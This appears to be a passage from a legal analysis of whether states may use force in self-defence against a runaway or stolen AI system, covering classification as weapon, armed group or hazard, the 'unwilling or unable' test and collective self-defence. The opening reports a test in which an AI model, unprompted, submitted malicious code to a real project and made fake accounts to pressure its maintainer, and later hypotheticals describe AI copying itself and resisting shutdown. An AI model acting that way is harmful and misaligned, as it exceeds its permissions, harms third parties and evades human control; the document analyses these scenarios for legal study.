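In version 2, as far as anyone knows, nobody is using the system. AI systems have already done harmful things without orders, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, was testing a model made by the AI company Anthropic, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. Nobody had told it to attack that project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the Institute published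 in October, reported that no harm had resulted.

The incident fell far short of an armed attack. It killed nobody, destroyed nothing and shut down no essential service, and the target was a private software project. It would not qualify even on the American view that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, because there was no force. State V might also notice that a British public body ran the test. That would make the conduct much easier to attribute to a state than in version 2, but it still would not make Britain an attacker. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) responds to AI systems that break out of their test environments by arguing for independent oversight, a more suitable remedy for events of this size.

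If a system did the same kind of thing on the scale of version 2, a lawyer could classify it as a weapon, something like an armed group, or a hazard like a fire. Existing law offers some support for each classification, but lawmakers wrote that law for people, and applying it to a system that nobody directs requires inference.

### The system as a weapon

Buchan treats armed force as requiring a weapon, and an AI-enabled system can be one. He expects such weapons to do things nobody intended, because their training data may be poor, they may change as they continue to learn after deployment, or an outsider may tamper with them. Gaeta, in an essay on war crimes, argues that the user of an autonomous weapon carries out the prohibited act even when the weapon engages a target nobody intended. Lewis, writing about AI in armed conflict, finds that current international law essentially presupposes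 that its legal agents are human beings, not artificial agents.

This classification keeps people answerable for what they release, and it fits version 3 easily.

But a weapon needs someone to use it. The airliners of 11 September 2001 became weapons because hijackers flew them into buildings. If an airliner hit one of those buildings after its engines failed, it might kill as many people, but nobody would have used it as a weapon. In version 2 the company built and ran the system but did not use it against anyone. Gaeta's argument does not apply here, because it concerns mistakes during a military attack that someone has already launched. If starting the program were enough to make the company the attacker, the British testers would also have been the attackers in July.

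### The system as an armed group

An advocate for State V could try to extend Kooijmans's reasoning by arguing that if an operation is still an armed attack when rebels carry it out instead of soldiers, it may still be one when a machine does. Tsagourias's view that the attacker's identity is irrelevant seems to lead to the same result. But Kooijmans and Tsagourias were both discussing groups of people, and Tsagourias's view still requires an attacker. The advocate would have to show that the system resembles an armed group in more than the damage it does.

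| Feature | Armed group | AI system in version 2 | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Members under some form of command | Copies on many servers, which may or may not coordinate | None |
| Aims | Usually public | Possible, but hard to establish | None |
| Capacity for violence | Depends on fighters and weapons | Can disable hospitals and power grids | Destroys whatever it reaches |
| Legal position | Not a state, but its members have legal duties | No legal personality and no members | None |

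The system is clearly capable of violence, but whether it is organised enough is less certain. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged whether an armed group was organised enough to be a party to a war by looking for signs such as a command structure, the ability to plan operations, and the ability to speak with one voice in negotiations. Copies of an AI system that divided up tasks and replaced each other when engineers shut one down might plan and coordinate better than many guerrilla groups, while copies that ran independently would be more like an ordinary computer worm. Investigators might not be able to tell which kind they faced until long after State V had to decide.

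The system's aims may also be unknown. It might be disabling hospitals as a side effect of taking over their servers to run more copies of itself. Or it might be cutting off power to the people trying to shut it down, which would look much more like an attack. If the law requires hostile intent, and a court accepted that a machine's aims can amount to it, State V would still have to show that the system aimed at State V. A system that disables hospitals everywhere, including in State H, has not singled out any state. State H would again cite the Oil Platforms judgment.

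Legal personality is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, since governments invoked self-defence against al-Qaeda, which was neither a state nor a party to the Charter. But al-Qaeda consisted of people, who had duties under criminal law and could surrender or be captured and tried. An AI system has no members, so if the law does not recognise the system itself, there is nobody else to hold to those duties. Kooijmans dropped the requirement that the attacker be a state, but he could still identify rebels as the attackers. If State V also drops the requirement that the attackers be human, it needs another way to distinguish an armed attack from a disaster.

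The classification would also be easy to abuse. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry could say that a rogue system was running in the rival's data centres, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check. A government could use the classification to disown a system that its own army had released.

### The system as a hazard

On the third classification, version 2 is a disaster with a technical cause. Fires, floods and epidemics cross borders and kill people, and governments fight them without having to identify an attacker. Lawyers then do not have to invent a new legal person or pretend that the company used a weapon. The company can still be liable for negligence, and State H can still be responsible for failing to take reasonable care.

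The ability to choose targets and evade capture does not by itself turn a danger into an attacker. State V would object to comparing the AI to a fire, because a fire does not guess passwords or move to another server when engineers try to contain it. An escaped tiger is a better comparison. It selects its victims and resists capture, but it does not commit an armed attack if it crosses a border and kills villagers.

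German law lets a person invoke self-defence only against an attack by a human being. Someone who kills a loose dog to avoid a bite relies on a separate rule of necessity. If the owner has set the dog on the victim, the dog is the owner's weapon and self-defence applies. International law need not copy this rule and has no equivalent for machines. Still, German law protects the victim in both situations without treating the loose dog as an attacker.

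### Whether the attacker must be able to receive a demand

The comparison with the tiger suggests that self-defence may require an opponent whom a state could deter or tell to stop. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who led the International Law Commission's early work on state responsibility, saw self-defence as the use of force in response to wrongful force. On that view, the attacker must be able to break a rule. A demand to stop can also affect whether force is necessary, since a state should not bomb an opponent who would have obeyed it.

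Ago did not persuade all of his colleagues, and his view is hard to reconcile with self-defence against armed groups if the ban on force does not bind them. The purpose of defensive force is to repel an attack, not to punish or persuade the attacker, so a state does not have to negotiate with its target. It may destroy an incoming missile, which cannot receive a demand, and it may fight suicide attackers whom no threat would deter. But somebody launched the missile, and the suicide attackers decided to attack, so neither example shows that a state can defend itself in this way when there is no attacker.

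AI systems complicate this because people can communicate with many of them. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the July scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet the model often answered that attacking would be harmful when the testers asked it separately. A system can therefore give a sensible answer about harm without changing its conduct. If a future system offered to restore State V's hospitals in return for access to more servers, and kept the bargain, the comparison with an armed group would be much more convincing, because State V could then make demands and expect them to have some effect.

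Version 2 contains nothing like that, so the adviser should treat the system as a hazard. State V then has no attacker to name and cannot rely on Article 51. It could still argue that the law ought to treat such a system like an armed group, but this would extend a contested rule about people to machines, which is untested. State V would do better to keep looking for evidence that someone is directing the system, because that person would then be the attacker and the system a weapon.

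## Deciding whether force may be used on the host state's territory

Suppose State V does find an attacker, an organised gang that has stolen the AI system and is using it to hold State V's hospitals to ransom. So many patients have died that the operation amounts to an armed attack, if a non-state group can commit one. The gang runs the system from a data centre in State H, whose government did not send the gang and does not control it. A missile aimed at the servers would hit State H's territory and might kill its citizens, even though State H has not attacked anyone.

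Some governments and scholars would allow the strike if State H is unwilling or unable to stop the gang. They treat this condition as part of the rule that defensive force must be necessary, since State V has no need to bomb a data centre that State H can and will shut down. Others say that State V needs either State H's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, even if the strike is necessary.

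### What the acting state has to do first

*Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012) gives the fullest account of the test. The test comes from the law of neutrality, which let a state at war act against enemy forces in a neutral country that would not or could not remove them. Deeks reviewed two centuries of practice, found almost no discussion of how a state should decide that a host is unwilling or unable, and therefore proposed a set of steps, based mostly on how states had justified their own actions.

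State V should first seek State H's consent, or at least offer to work with it. If State H refuses, State V should ask it to deal with the gang itself. The request ensures that State H knows about the problem, and State V can hand over its evidence at the same time. Virtually every state that has publicly defended force of this kind has claimed that it asked first. Before British forces raided the German ship *Altmark* in Norwegian waters during the Second World War, Britain invited Norway to investigate whether the ship was carrying British prisoners.

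Deeks would excuse State V from asking State H only if State V had strong reasons to think that a request would be useless or would damage its defence, for example because State H's officials would warn the gang. The United States apparently feared such a warning in 2011, when it raided Osama bin Laden's hiding place without telling Pakistan.

State V then has to judge fairly whether State H controls the area and has the forces to act. In 1970 the United States justified attacking North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia partly by arguing that Cambodia had lost control of the border region, which Cambodia accepted. Russia was less convincing in 2002, when it used force against Chechen rebels in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. Georgia said it was dealing with the problem, and the United States had already begun to train Georgia's forces. Deeks suggests that this is one reason other states condemned Russia.

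If State H proposes a plan, State V has to consider whether a reasonable state would expect it to end the attacks. Deeks imagines a host that offers to send police against 1,000 well-armed rebels when the victim thinks only an army could defeat them. State V should also allow State H a reasonable time, which depends on how soon the next attack is likely. If another attack has already begun, State V may have no time to ask.

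Deeks concedes that the steps favour states with the power to use force abroad, because those states supplied most of the explanations behind the steps, but hopes that a detailed test will still restrain these states better than a vague one.

### Consent

If State H's government consents to the operation, State V does not need to meet the unwilling or unable test. It does not need Article 51 either, at least for what it does in State H, so it can rely on consent even if nobody has committed an armed attack. Consent is especially useful in version 2, where there is no attacker and State H has a strong reason to accept help because its own hospitals are failing.

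Deeks prefers express consent from a head of state or a similarly senior official. An invitation from the company that owns the data centre would not be enough. State V must also stay within the limits of State H's consent. Terranova cites an example from the International Law Commission, in which a state's consent to foreign commercial aircraft flying over its territory does not cover flights carrying troops. State H could likewise let State V's engineers cut the power to one building but refuse an air strike.

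### The letters on Syria

The test received most attention during the war against Islamic State, an armed group that had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. On 23 September 2014 the United States wrote to the United Nations to justify bombing the group in Syria, claiming that states must be able to defend themselves when the host government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks". Corten (2016), in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test*, points out that Syria was fighting Islamic State and asking other governments for support. The United States complained that Syria had failed to stop the group, not that it had helped or tolerated it. The United States never asked for Syria's consent, although asking is Deeks's first step.

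By Corten's count, 15 states took part in the bombing, but only the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey explicitly invoked the "unwilling or unable" test at the United Nations, while Germany did so by implication. Britain and France claimed self-defence without mentioning Syria's unwillingness or inability, and the Arab members of the coalition sent the Security Council no report on their operations in Syria. Iraq, which the coalition was meant to be defending, asked for help and gave its consent but did not cite Article 51. Canada's foreign minister told parliament in October 2014 that there was no legal basis for acting in Syria, but less than six months later Canada endorsed the American position.

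Elena Chachko and Deeks are more confident, writing in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that a growing number of states accept the test. They looked beyond the coalition's statements at the United Nations. Terranova reports that they list ten explicit supporters: Corten's four plus Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Israel and Russia. Russia's support is doubtful. It relied on the test in Georgia in 2002, but in 2014 it called American strikes in Syria without the government's consent an act of aggression. Iran, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba also objected.

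### The meeting of February 2021 and later statements

On 24 February 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of the Security Council on self-defence against non-state actors, where governments could explain their view of the law without having to judge a particular strike. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* sorts their statements into four groups.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
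| No force without the host's consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |
| Force possible if the host has no authority or control at all in the area | Austria |
| A broad right to use force against non-state attackers | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Hard to classify | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |

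The other 13 participants took no clear position. In its official summary, Mexico (2021) reported "no common view" on the issue. The next day the United States bombed facilities in Syria used by Iraqi militias, again without Syria's consent.

The most detailed recent statement by a government is a position paper that Mexico (2025) sent to the United Nations in January 2025. Mexico "categorically rejects" the test as a justification for force. It argues that the words "unwilling" and "unable" are so vague that strong states can apply them to almost any weak one. It also complains that a few states, all of which have relied on the test, have blocked its attempts since 2022 to have a United Nations committee discuss Article 51.

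Scholars still disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence on the host state's territory. Kreß remained uncertain in 2026. According to the *Introduction* to the same journal issue, Tsagourias argues that when an armed group attacks from another state's territory, self-defence permits force against the group and also excuses what would otherwise be a wrong against the host state.

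### Whether the practice has made law

In the Syrian case, Corten finds neither a general practice supporting the test nor acceptance of it as law. The intervening states gave different reasons, and some gave none. In November 2015 the Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State, but only in compliance with international law. The resolution did not mention self-defence.

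Corten also objects that the American version would in effect require hosts to succeed at prevention, when their legal duty is only to try. A host could lose its protection merely because its measures failed. Syria was trying, but effort alone would not have satisfied the United States.

Supporters might point out that most governments have not protested. Mexico answers that silence counts as acceptance only if a state knew about the practice and had a fair chance to respond. Governments have invoked Article 51 at least 78 times since 2021, according to Mexico's paper, but the United Nations does not circulate their reports to all members, and small delegations struggle to find them. Mexico's argument is persuasive for obscure reports but less so for Syria, since every foreign ministry knew about that bombing campaign.

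Scholars may have made the "unwilling or unable" test look better established than it is. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015) gives the example of a text that presents the test as a consequence of state practice but cites only Deeks's article. Deeks had admitted finding no case in which a state clearly said that it followed the test out of legal obligation. According to *Challenging the "Unwilling or Unable" Test*, more than 240 international lawyers from 36 countries signed a plea in 2016 against the abuse of self-defence in response to terrorism, partly to contest the test.

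Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, replies that counting supporters and opponents partly misses the point. States have accepted that an attack by a non-state group can trigger self-defence even if no state was involved. That right would be of little use if the victim state could never act where the group is. Ruys adds that the host state need not have done anything wrong. The law of state responsibility already excuses some breaches committed in distress or necessity, even though the injured state is innocent.

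Ruys's reply weakens the claim that an innocent host can never lose its protection, but it does not prove that this particular test is the law. A government could accept that armed groups can commit armed attacks and still insist on the host's consent, or allow only Austria's narrow exception. State V can cite the test as a position that several governments have taken seriously for years, but not as a settled rule, and it should expect protests from states that reject it.

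### Three kinds of host

If State H denies that there is a danger, it is not necessarily unwilling to deal with it, because it may honestly doubt State V's evidence. If the gang has hidden its use of the servers, State H may see only an ordinary customer. State V should therefore share what it knows before it calls State H unwilling. State V may want to protect its intelligence sources, but Deeks warns that a state that withholds its evidence will face strong challenges later unless it can prove its case some other way. A government that refuses to look at good evidence is much closer to being unwilling than one that has examined it and disagrees.

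The test best fits a host that accepts that the danger is real but will not stop it. For example, the gang's servers might also run State H's banks, and its government might refuse to turn them off because of the disruption. State V still has to consider any reasonable alternative, such as disconnecting the gang's machines from the internet instead of destroying the building. If State H orders the data centre to keep the gang's system running, it may become an attacker, in which case State V would no longer need the test.

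Force is hardest to justify against a host that has lost control. Ohlin (2022) argues that an unwilling host's culpability justifies infringing its sovereignty. An unable host is not culpable in the same way, so this justification does not apply to it. Ohlin suggests that this may be one of the rare true conflicts of rights in international law, in which the victim and the host have equal rights and the law favours neither.

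The existing precedents for inability also fit AI badly. Germany and Belgium justified force in Syria by pointing to territory that the Syrian government did not effectively control. But State H's police can enter the data centre, even if nobody there can control the system. If they can cut off the power, State H is able to stop that copy, however little it understands the software. Russia's 2021 position would also help State H. Russia held that if a government is using all available means and is open to cooperation, other states must ask for its consent, and poor relations are no excuse for not asking.

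### A system that no state can stop

Under the test, State V has to assess State H's ability but not its own. This hardly mattered when a strong army was pursuing guerrillas in a weak state, but it matters a great deal if the gang's system has copied itself so widely that no government knows how to stop it. State H's failure then does not show that State V would do any better, and force that cannot stop or reduce an attack is hard to call necessary. State V might still justify destroying one data centre if it had evidence, beyond State H's failure, that this would slow the system down and save lives.

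If copies of the AI run in thirty states, State V has to apply the test to each state separately. State H's inability to shut down its copies does not entitle State V to bomb a neighbouring state that can shut down its own. Bombing one data centre will also achieve little if copies elsewhere can take over its work. An agreement among all thirty governments to switch off their servers at the same time would probably work better than air strikes on one state after another.

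If copies are running on State V's own territory and it cannot remove them, State V is an unable host too. Another state whose hospitals are failing could then use State V's reasoning to justify bombing it.

In Version 3, State V does not need the test to strike State H, because State H is the attacker. But if State H's system has spread to servers in a third state, State V needs the test to strike there. This more familiar problem is close to the old neutrality cases, in which one side in a war used a neutral country's territory against the other.

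### Terranova's proposals for AI

Terranova expects terrorists and other armed groups to use AI as a weapon, and expects defences to lag behind. The poorest states would be the least able to stop such attacks being launched from their territory, so richer states could easily find them "unable" and use force there. Terranova mainly proposes removing inability from the test. A host state would then lose its protection only if it refused both to deal with the attacker and to accept help that could reasonably be expected to work.

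This would give a willing host only limited protection. If State V decided after a joint operation that the help State H had allowed was not enough, Terranova would let it go further without State H's approval. State V could bomb a host that had cooperated but refused, for example, to admit foreign troops. State V would also judge whether the joint operation had failed.

If inability remains part of the test, Terranova would encourage the victim state to set out facts in its letter to the Security Council showing that it can deal with the threat better than the host can. Terranova recognises that the victim may be just as unable as the host, and that using force would make no sense if it were futile. But Terranova would not require this showing, so the victim could still decide to act without it.

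Neither proposal covers accidents. Terranova assumes that a non-state group has already used AI to commit an armed attack, and concentrates on physical attacks, such as a terrorist group sending a swarm of partly autonomous drones to attack crowds. In version 2 there is no such group, and the harm comes through computer networks. State H is also unlikely to be one of the poor states Terranova worries about, since a company there can build advanced AI. State V should still offer technical help before it considers force. State H may accept, and a refusal would be useful evidence if an attacker were later discovered.

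### The missing armed attack

The unwilling or unable test applies only after an armed attack. Deeks starts from a state that has suffered one, and Chachko and Deeks require both an armed attack by the non-state group and a host state that is unwilling or unable to deal with it. In version 1, a refusal by State H to halt the company's training run would not be an armed attack. In version 2, nobody has attacked State V, even if State H is completely unable to stop the system.

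This gap is easy to miss in a legal argument. Suppose State V's lawyer writes that a system in State H threatens millions of people, that State V has asked State H to stop it, that State H has failed, and that State V must therefore defend itself under Article 51. The first three statements may all be true, and they resemble Deeks's test because they describe a danger, a request and an unable host, but the lawyer has not identified anyone who attacked State V.

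The word "threat" makes it harder to notice when a state hasn't identified an armed attack. In its 2014 letter, the United States called Islamic State a threat to Iraq and many other countries, then turned to the failings of the state where the threat was located. Islamic State had attacked Iraq, so the United States had an armed attack to cite. In his letter to Congress about the drug cartels, President Trump also complained of the host states' failings, but he had no such attack to cite.

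Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, object that supporters of the test move the argument from attribution to necessity. Mexico similarly complains that the test gives no criteria for attributing an armed attack to anyone. Considering only necessity would greatly help State V, because a catastrophe that is killing its citizens clearly gives it a need to act.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has the same weakness. It normally requires peaceful measures first. If those failed, the state considering force would have good evidence that only force would work, but still no evidence that anyone had attacked it.

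## Identifying the victim state when every state is threatened

Article 51 requires an armed attack on a member of the United Nations, so State V's adviser has to identify the victim as well as the attacker. If State V is the victim, it may act in individual self-defence. If another state is the victim, State V may use force only in collective self-defence and at that state's request. Advocates of force against AI usually say that the danger is to everyone. That could mean that every state is a victim and may act without a request from another. It could also mean that no state is a victim, in which case no state can make the request that collective self-defence requires.

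A state can be the victim of an armed attack only if there is one. So suppose that the gang that stole the AI system now uses it against hospitals worldwide, and that this operation counts as an armed attack.

### The declaration and the request

In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it was defending El Salvador. The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 195 that the victim must "form and declare the view" that it has suffered an armed attack. Another state may not use force in the victim's defence on the basis of "its own assessment of the situation".

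The judges then asked whether the victim must also request help, and looked for an answer in the treaties of the American states. The 1947 Rio Treaty provides that each party decides on its immediate measures "on the request of the State or States directly attacked", even though it also counts an armed attack on one American state as an attack on all of them, which might seem to let every party respond as a victim. The Court thought the request provision significant, and held in paragraph 199 that collective self-defence under customary law requires both the declaration and a request from the state that regards itself as the victim.

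El Salvador supplied both, but very late. The Court accepted that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran guerrillas between July 1979 and the early months of 1981. American operations against Nicaragua began in the second half of 1981. On 3 April 1984, El Salvador's representative complained to the Security Council of "open foreign intervention" by Nicaragua, but did not mention an armed attack or a request for American help. El Salvador first mentioned its requests on 15 August 1984, when it applied to intervene in the case. It said that it had been a victim of aggression since at least 1980 and had asked the United States for help on various dates. It explained that it had not wanted to accuse Nicaragua earlier because it had hoped to reach an understanding.

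In paragraph 236, the judges said they drew "no strict legal conclusion" from these dates, but they used them as evidence of what El Salvador had believed. When the arms traffic was at its height, the states concerned had not behaved as if an armed attack were under way. Honduras and Costa Rica, which the United States also claimed to be defending, supported its case even less. Honduras accused Nicaragua of aggression but wanted a regional solution, and Costa Rica stressed its neutrality.

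The late declaration was one of several reasons the American defence failed. The Court had already held that supplying arms is not an armed attack. It also found the American operations unnecessary, because they began months after the Salvadoran government had beaten back the guerrillas' main offensive in January 1981. Still, if State V wants to rely on another state's request, it should have one in writing, dated before the strike.

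### Jennings's objection

Robert Jennings, dissenting in International Court of Justice (1986), found these rules too formal. He agreed that the victim must really need help and want it, and that the helper must be able to show both. But he thought it might sometimes be unrealistic to expect a formal declaration and request. Version 2 supports his view, because a government whose power grid and communications have failed may be unable to make either.

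He also thought the Court had misunderstood collective self-defence. Its approach allowed what he called "vicarious defence", in which a state could act as another's champion once the formal requirements were met. In his view, the helper must also be defending itself in some measure. He quoted the 1952 edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard treatise, which allows a state to help another whose safety and independence it considers vital to its own. He read the inter-American treaties the same way, as a system that had really tied its members' security together.

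Jennings meant his condition as a further restriction, to stop powerful states from intervening in distant conflicts. In a worldwide catastrophe it would not restrict any state, because every state would have a stake in stopping the system. State V could cite Jennings to excuse the lack of a formal request for help, but not to justify defending a state that does not want its help.

### How formal a request must be

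Green, in *The 'additional' criteria for collective self-defence*, compared the request and declaration criteria with what states have done since 1945 and concluded that only the request is legally required. He had not yet made a full survey, but he found no claim of collective self-defence made without a request, and no case in which other states had remarked on a missing declaration.

Governments have argued about requests for help throughout this period. When Britain sent troops to Jordan in 1958, it relied heavily on Jordan's appeal for help, and the Soviet Union objected that the appeal had come after the event. In 1968 the Soviet Union claimed that Czechoslovakia had invited the Warsaw Pact armies. The United States, Canada and Denmark replied that the country's legitimate representatives had issued no such invitation, and Czechoslovakia's foreign ministry called the operation an illegal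 occupation. In 1990 Kuwait formally announced that Iraq had invaded it, but the states that came to its aid cited its requests rather than the announcement.

The International Court of Justice seems to have moved in the same direction. Green points out that it mentioned the request but not the declaration in both *Oil Platforms* (2003) and its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo. Green reached the same conclusion in a later book chapter, *The Purported Declaration and Request Requirements for Collective Self-Defence* (2024).

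The form of the request is less certain. Ruys has tentatively suggested that close military coordination or a joint report to the Security Council might be enough to prove the victim's approval. Green liked the idea but found no state practice to support it, and thought at least one test case would be needed.

The American strikes on Iran come close to being one. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), the United States claimed to have acted in collective self-defence of Israel and "in close coordination" with its government, but did not mention a request. The Mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), sent after a second and larger campaign had begun on 28 February, did not mention one either. On 21 April, the State Department's Legal Adviser said that the United States was fighting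 "at the request of" Israel and that it had already explained this in its letters. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces the statement.

By then, as Just Security noted, the war was almost two months old. The delay resembles El Salvador's, although Israel was fighting alongside the Americans and plainly wanted them there. The Legal Adviser may have added the request because coordination alone looked too weak. The episode does not show that other states accept coordination as a substitute for a request, because critics focused on a more basic defect. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* objects that the March letter never identifies the Iranian armed attack on Israel that the United States was helping to repel. Even a well-documented request from Israel could not make up for that omission.

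Green (2024), in *The Manner and Form of a Collective Self-Defence Request*, raises the further open questions of whether a state can address a request to the world at large, make it secretly, or make it in advance by joining a defence treaty. With clearer wording, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty might serve as a standing request from each party to the others, but it still could not turn a shared danger into an armed attack on each of them. Even the Rio Treaty, which treats an attack on one state as an attack on all, requires that one state has been attacked.

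### An attack on every state

If the gang sets out to disable every hospital on Earth, State V's hospitals are among its targets, so State V is a victim in its own right and doesn't need another state's request to act in self-defence. This holds even though 192 other states are also victims, just as a country that invades three neighbours on one morning has attacked all three. Similarly, Article 46 of the Articles on State Responsibility, in the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002), lets each of several injured states make its own claim over the same wrongful act. Article 46 concerns legal claims rather than force, but it would be strange if a state lost its right to defend itself because the attacker had also targeted others.

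The gang might instead release the system without caring where it does damage. State H would then argue that an attack "against" a state must be directed at it, and would cite the Court's remark that Iran's mines were not "aimed specifically" at the United States. State V would reply that "against" can also describe where the harm falls. If hundreds of patients have died in its hospitals, State V is a victim in any ordinary sense, even if the gang never meant to harm it in particular.

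State V has the better argument when the damage on its territory is grave, because otherwise an attacker could avoid Article 51 by choosing its targets at random. But no court has adopted State V's reading, and a government that accepts it must also accept it when its own weapons hit another state by mistake.

### An attack on no state in particular

Some worldwide harm has no obvious national victim. If the gang's system cut communications cables on the bed of the high seas and slowed the internet everywhere, few governments could honestly say they had suffered an armed attack. If none could, no state could request help as the victim.

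Harm can also be spread so thinly that no single state can easily show it suffered an armed attack. Suppose the system kills five people in each of the 193 member states of the United Nations, 965 in total. State V could easily show that the attack was grave if all 965 had died there, but with five deaths it may have suffered only force short of an armed attack. A lawyer might try to add the deaths together, because the International Court of Justice spoke of the scale and effects of an operation, and this is one operation. But France and Singapore, which allow small cyberattacks to be added together, do not discuss adding up the losses of different countries. The Court also held, in paragraph 211 of the Nicaragua judgment, that states have no right of collective armed response to acts short of an armed attack. So the 193 states cannot safely assume that pooling their losses would give them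 a right of self-defense that none of them has alone.

In version 1, nobody has been harmed yet. All 193 states face the same risk, so State V has no better claim to be the victim than any other. It can argue that it expects to become a victim, but whether that argument succeeds depends on the rules about future attacks.

Version 3 is much simpler because State H's military aimed the system at State V, so State V is the victim and can ask its allies for help. A neighbour that the system hit by accident may find it hard to prove an armed attack on itself, because nobody meant to harm it. But if State V asks for its help, the neighbour can act in State V's defence without proving that it was attacked itself.

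### When the victims disagree

The gang's data centre is in State H, whose hospitals are failing too. State H can therefore ask for help as a victim, but nobody can ask on its behalf. According to Green, Syria took this position when the American-led coalition bombed Islamic State on its territory at Iraq's request, arguing that the request had to come from Syria itself. Supporters of the unwilling or unable test would answer that Iraq, as the victim, could invite help wherever its attacker was based. Neither side claimed that Iraq could consent for Syria.

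State V would have a weaker case if it claimed to be bombing State H for State H's own good. In a 2008 letter that Green quotes, Azerbaijan said that if a third state sent troops uninvited into a victim's territory, supposedly to help, the victim would regard this as "another armed attack". State H could say the same about a missile from State V. State V should therefore rest its case on the harm to itself and, if it needs to act on State H's territory without consent, on the unwilling or unable test.

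Suppose next that State V wants to strike and most of the other victim states object. International law does not require a majority of victims to approve individual self-defence, so State V keeps its right. But it cannot count deaths in the objecting states towards its legal case, because a state that refuses help is not asking to be defended. The objections may also show that force is unnecessary. If the other governments are about to switch off their servers together and fear that an air strike will wreck the plan, State V will struggle to explain why it could not wait.

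The strike might also harm a neighbouring state. The data centre may run that state's ambulance service, or the gang's system may move to servers there after losing one site. Article 21 of the UN General Assembly's text excuses a lawful measure of self-defence, but it does not specify whether the excuse holds against a bystander. The neighbour has attacked nobody and does not host the gang. It could also argue that if State V counts as a victim because harm fell on its territory, whatever the gang intended, then the neighbour is a victim of State V's strike for the same reason. State V should warn the neighbour, help it move its ambulance service, and choose a method that spares it, such as cutting off the gang's machines.

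### Acting for humanity

State V may be tempted to avoid these quarrels by saying that it acts for humanity. Governments already use similar language. In its June 2025 letter, the US Mission to the United Nations described Iran's nuclear programme as a threat both to Israel and to "international peace and security". Israel can be the victim of an armed attack, but a threat to international peace and security is a matter for the Security Council and does not give any one state a right of self-defence.

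In 1970 the International Court of Justice said that a state owes some obligations to the international community as a whole, so all states have a legal interest in them. Lawyers call these *erga omnes* obligations, from the Latin for "towards all". The Court's examples included the bans on aggression and genocide and the protection of people from slavery and racial discrimination. The International Law Commission (2007) declined to list them all because it expected the category to change. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court also treated the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as one owed to all states. State V could argue that a duty to contain dangerous AI belongs in the same category, though no court has decided this.

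Article 48 allows a state that was not injured by such a breach to demand that the responsible state stop, promise not to do it again, and make reparation to those harmed. The International Law Commission describes this list as exhaustive. It illustrates the difference from an injured state's rights with a 1923 case about Germany's refusal to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. France, whose national had borne the loss, sought and won damages. Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, asked only for a ruling that Germany was in the wrong.

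Article 54, which an advocate of force would cite, preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" to end the breach, but it does not make any otherwise unlawful measure lawful. Under Article 50, even an injured state's countermeasures must respect the Charter's ban on force, and it would be odd if an uninjured state could do more. Even for the most serious breaches of the most fundamental rules, Article 41 requires states to cooperate "through lawful means". Under Article 59, none of these Articles affects the Charter.

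The International Law Commission was cautious even about peaceful countermeasures by uninjured states, calling the practice controversial and "embryonic". A state that has suffered no harm can safely take steps that are unfriendly but break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid to State H. It can also sue if a court has jurisdiction. All of this assumes that State H has broken a duty, for example by ignoring clear warnings about the company, because Article 48 applies to states and not to gangs or software.

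The law treats complaints differently from force because many states can complain about the same wrong with little harm, even if they are mistaken. If a breach of an obligation owed to everyone also gave every state a right to use force, any of 193 governments could start a war over a wrong done to someone else, based on its own view of the facts. The Court refused to allow that in paragraph 195, even where the wrong was an armed attack.

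### A count of 193 states

To compare the rules, suppose the gang's attack has caused grave harm in 120 of the 193 member states, including State V and State H. Another 50 have had short power cuts, and the other 23 have so far been unaffected.

| Harm suffered | Number of states | May it act on its own account? | May it act for a gravely harmed state that asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm, excluding State H | 119, including State V | Yes, if harm on its territory is enough | Yes |
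| Grave harm in the host state | 1 (State H) | Yes, and it can use its own police at home without Article 51 | Yes |
| Short power cuts | 50 | No on the majority view; yes on the American view if the cuts were an illegal use of force | Yes |
| None so far | 23 | Not on the basis of harm already done | Yes |

Each "yes" in the table is subject to the other tests, including the dispute over attacks by non-state groups and the rules on using force in State H. If the law requires the gang to have singled out its victim, and it did not, every "yes" becomes a "no" except the one for State H's power to police its own territory.

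State V now announces that it will bomb the data centre. Of the other 119 gravely harmed states, 12 ask for military help, 70 (including State H) object, and 37 say nothing. State V may act for itself and for the 12. It cannot claim to defend the 70, and inferring a request from the silence of the 37 would be risky. The 73 states with little or no harm can join only on behalf of the 12, at least on the majority view. If the 12 addressed their requests to State V alone, the 73 should ask them for separate requests.

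Sixty-nine of the 70 objectors cannot veto the strike, although any that it would harm can complain on that ground. State H's objection carries more weight because the bombs would fall on its territory, and State V would have to overcome it with the unwilling or unable test. A change of government could complicate the count further. *The Issuer of a Collective Self-Defence Request* (Green 2024) describes the question of who can validly speak for the victim as among the most controversial, and a catastrophe could easily leave a country with two rival cabinets, one asking for help and the other refusing it.

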